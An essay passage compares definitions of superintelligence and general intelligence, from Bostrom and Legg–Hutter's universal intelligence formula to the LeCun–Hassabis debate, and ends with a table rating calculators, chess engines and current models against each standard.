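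Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". The word "virtually" allows for exceptions like noughts and crosses. Bostrom says that the chess program Deep Fritz is not a superintelligence, because it is smart only within chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote his remark that many machines and animals already perform at superhuman levels in narrow domains. His examples are calculators, chess programs and bats, which interpret sonar better than people do. Bostrom thinks the profound questions arise only when a machine is general enough to replace people in all domains.

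He does allow people to speak of superintelligence in one domain if they state the restriction. An "engineering superintelligence", for example, would vastly outperform the best human engineers at engineering. By this usage, Stockfish is a chess superintelligence, if we call it an intellect. Smith's title *Superintelligence is already here, today* would then be true with "in chess" added, but it would be a much weaker claim.

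Mathematics is harder to judge. GPT-6 Astra has solved some problems before experts did, but that may not amount to vastly outperforming them across the whole subject.

Bostrom also describes a "speed superintelligence", a system that can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. This fits Smith's picture of an AI that reads a whole scientific literature in minutes. Today's models are fast, but they can't do everything a human mind can do, so they don't meet Bostrom's definition.

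Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition still for artificial superintelligence (ASI), comparing the machine with large groups of people. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than such groups at virtually everything, and perhaps ten times faster. This definition excludes AlphaGo and AlphaFold because each works in only one domain.

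They chose these limits partly so that the experts couldn't win by first building an ASI and then asking it for the answer. But the experts could still build narrow machines, which makes it hard to say what people can do without machines. People created AlphaZero seven years after 2010, though with newer chips, so a team told to play superhuman chess might write a chess engine.

Genewein and colleagues add that a system with expert-level skill, but no better, across a broad range of tasks would arguably also be a form of superintelligence. This is close to Smith's argument that a machine can surpass people by being an expert in everything at once. Genewein and colleagues' standard is much weaker than Bostrom's, so two people could agree about what a machine can do but disagree about whether it is superintelligent.

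### A sum over every environment

All of these standards compare machines with people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define intelligence without mentioning people at all, as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here can be a game, a maze or any other situation in which the agent acts, observes what happens and receives rewards. Their formula is

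intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and it is never more than 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could in principle describe and that has limited total rewards. Each extra bit in K halves the environment's weight, so the simplest environments count the most.

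Legg and Hutter couldn't weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They give simpler ones more weight because intelligent people favour simple explanations. On an IQ test, the right number to follow 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its next value is 58. We choose 10 because its rule is simpler, and the weights reward an agent that also favours simpler rules.

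Suppose that there are only three environments, with K equal to 1, 2 and 3. Their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A specialist that gets the full reward in the third environment and nothing in the others scores

0.125 × 1 = 0.125

A generalist that gets half the reward in all three scores

(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) × 0.5 = 0.4375

The generalist comes out 3.5 times as intelligent, although the specialist beats it in the most complex environment.

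This result depends on the specialist's environment being the complex one. If it were the simplest, with K equal to 1, the specialist would score 0.5 and beat the generalist. Halmes notes that one could criticise the measure for giving a very high weight to the simplest problems. The ranking can also change while the agents stay the same, because K depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for the specialist's environment, that environment could have the shortest program. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the choice of language can change the ranking, though they expect this to matter little for highly intelligent machines as long as the language is simple.

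Deep Blue gets a very low score for the same reason as the specialist. If the shortest program for chess took just 1,000 bits, chess would have a weight of 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), and Deep Blue can do almost nothing in any other environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple learning program that records which rewards followed each action and usually repeats the most rewarding one. That program would be hopeless at chess, but it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere. They point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers rewrote it.

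AlphaZero could be measured by its chess network, which is narrow, or by its training method, which also works for other board games. Genewein and colleagues say that the ideal agent in this theory is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a training method rather than a trained model. AlphaZero's method would score higher than its chess network, but it would still fail in environments that don't look like board games.

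Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for computing K. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and no method can always determine which of those will eventually stop and which will run forever. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating an agent's score by testing it on a random sample of environments, but they left that for later.

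Legg and Hutter's definition puts people and machines on one scale, but nobody knows where either belongs on it. People should handle very simple environments well, but much of the human brain processes information from the senses, and that ability would not help in most computable environments. Legg and Hutter therefore wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

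### Is human intelligence general?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, goes further than Legg and Hutter's doubt. In December 2025 he said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He thinks people are highly specialised and only imagine that they are general. For example, he said people "suck" at chess because they don't have enough memory to explore a large tree of moves. Fast Company's *Yann LeCun calls BS on "artificial general intelligence"* (2025) also reports his view that people can't match a calculator's speed or accuracy at mathematics.

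Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that the brain can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it amazing that people had invented chess, and that Magnus Carlsen could play it so well with a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering.

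A few weeks later, LeCun and three co-authors set out his side more fully in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that we overlook this because people in general are bad at the game. They also argue that even if the brain could learn anything given unlimited time and memory, people have little of either and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

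LeCun's explanation of why people are bad at chess is incomplete. DeepMind's network reached grandmaster level in fast games by evaluating each legal move, without searching or remembering a tree of later moves. But he is right that people play far below the limit of what is possible in chess, so a machine's victory over them is weaker evidence of general intelligence.

Hassabis's idea of generality can't distinguish people from today's AI models, because he says that brains and these models are both approximately Turing machines, computers that can in principle carry out any computation. Yet a month later he called the models "nowhere near" human level. He must therefore judge actual systems by something else, such as how consistently they perform and whether they can invent something as well as Carlsen plays chess.

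The two men disagree less than their language suggests. Both accept that people specialise to some degree, and LeCun doesn't deny that people can learn an impressive range of skills. Whether "general" is the right word doesn't affect the comparison with machines. A machine would surpass people if it did better across the range of things people do, even if that range is a tiny part of what is possible.

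Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as the field's goal with superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system with this intelligence could learn to outperform people at any important task they do, and could also do useful tasks that people can't. The proposed measure is how quickly a system learns new tasks. AlphaZero does well on this measure because it overtook Stockfish in four hours, but it could learn only board games. Goldfeder and colleagues don't claim that any system has reached the goal.

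They fault most rival definitions, including Chollet's, for treating human abilities or some other limited set of tasks as general. They also call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no finite system can do well in every computable environment, but a scale can be useful even if nothing can reach the top of it. They criticise OpenAI's definition because the list of tasks to test keeps growing, but their own standard has a similar problem, since someone has to decide what counts as "anything important".

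### The verdicts

The table lists the standards roughly from least to most demanding, except for universal intelligence, which doesn't fit the order. "Disputed" means that researchers disagree about the machine or that the wording supports more than one answer, and "unknown" means that the measurement is missing.

| Standard | Calculator | Stockfish | AlphaZero | Strongest models of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
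| Better than the best human at one task | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at some tasks |
| Superhuman narrow AI (Level 5) | Disputed: its makers' table calls it non-AI | Yes | Yes | Doesn't apply: not narrow |
| Superintelligence in one stated domain | Disputed: may not be an intellect | Yes, if it counts as an intellect | Yes, if it counts as an intellect | Disputed, even in mathematics |
| Competent AGI (Level 2) | No | No | No | Disputed |
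| Full marks in all ten cognitive domains | No | No | No | Unknown: GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025 |
| Better than people at most economically valuable work | No | No | No | No if physical work counts, otherwise disputed |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | No | No | No | No |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | No | No | No | No |
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | No | No | No | No |
| Better than large groups of experts at virtually everything | No | No | No | No |
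| Higher universal intelligence than a person | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | Disputed: depends on whether the network or the training method counts | Unknown |
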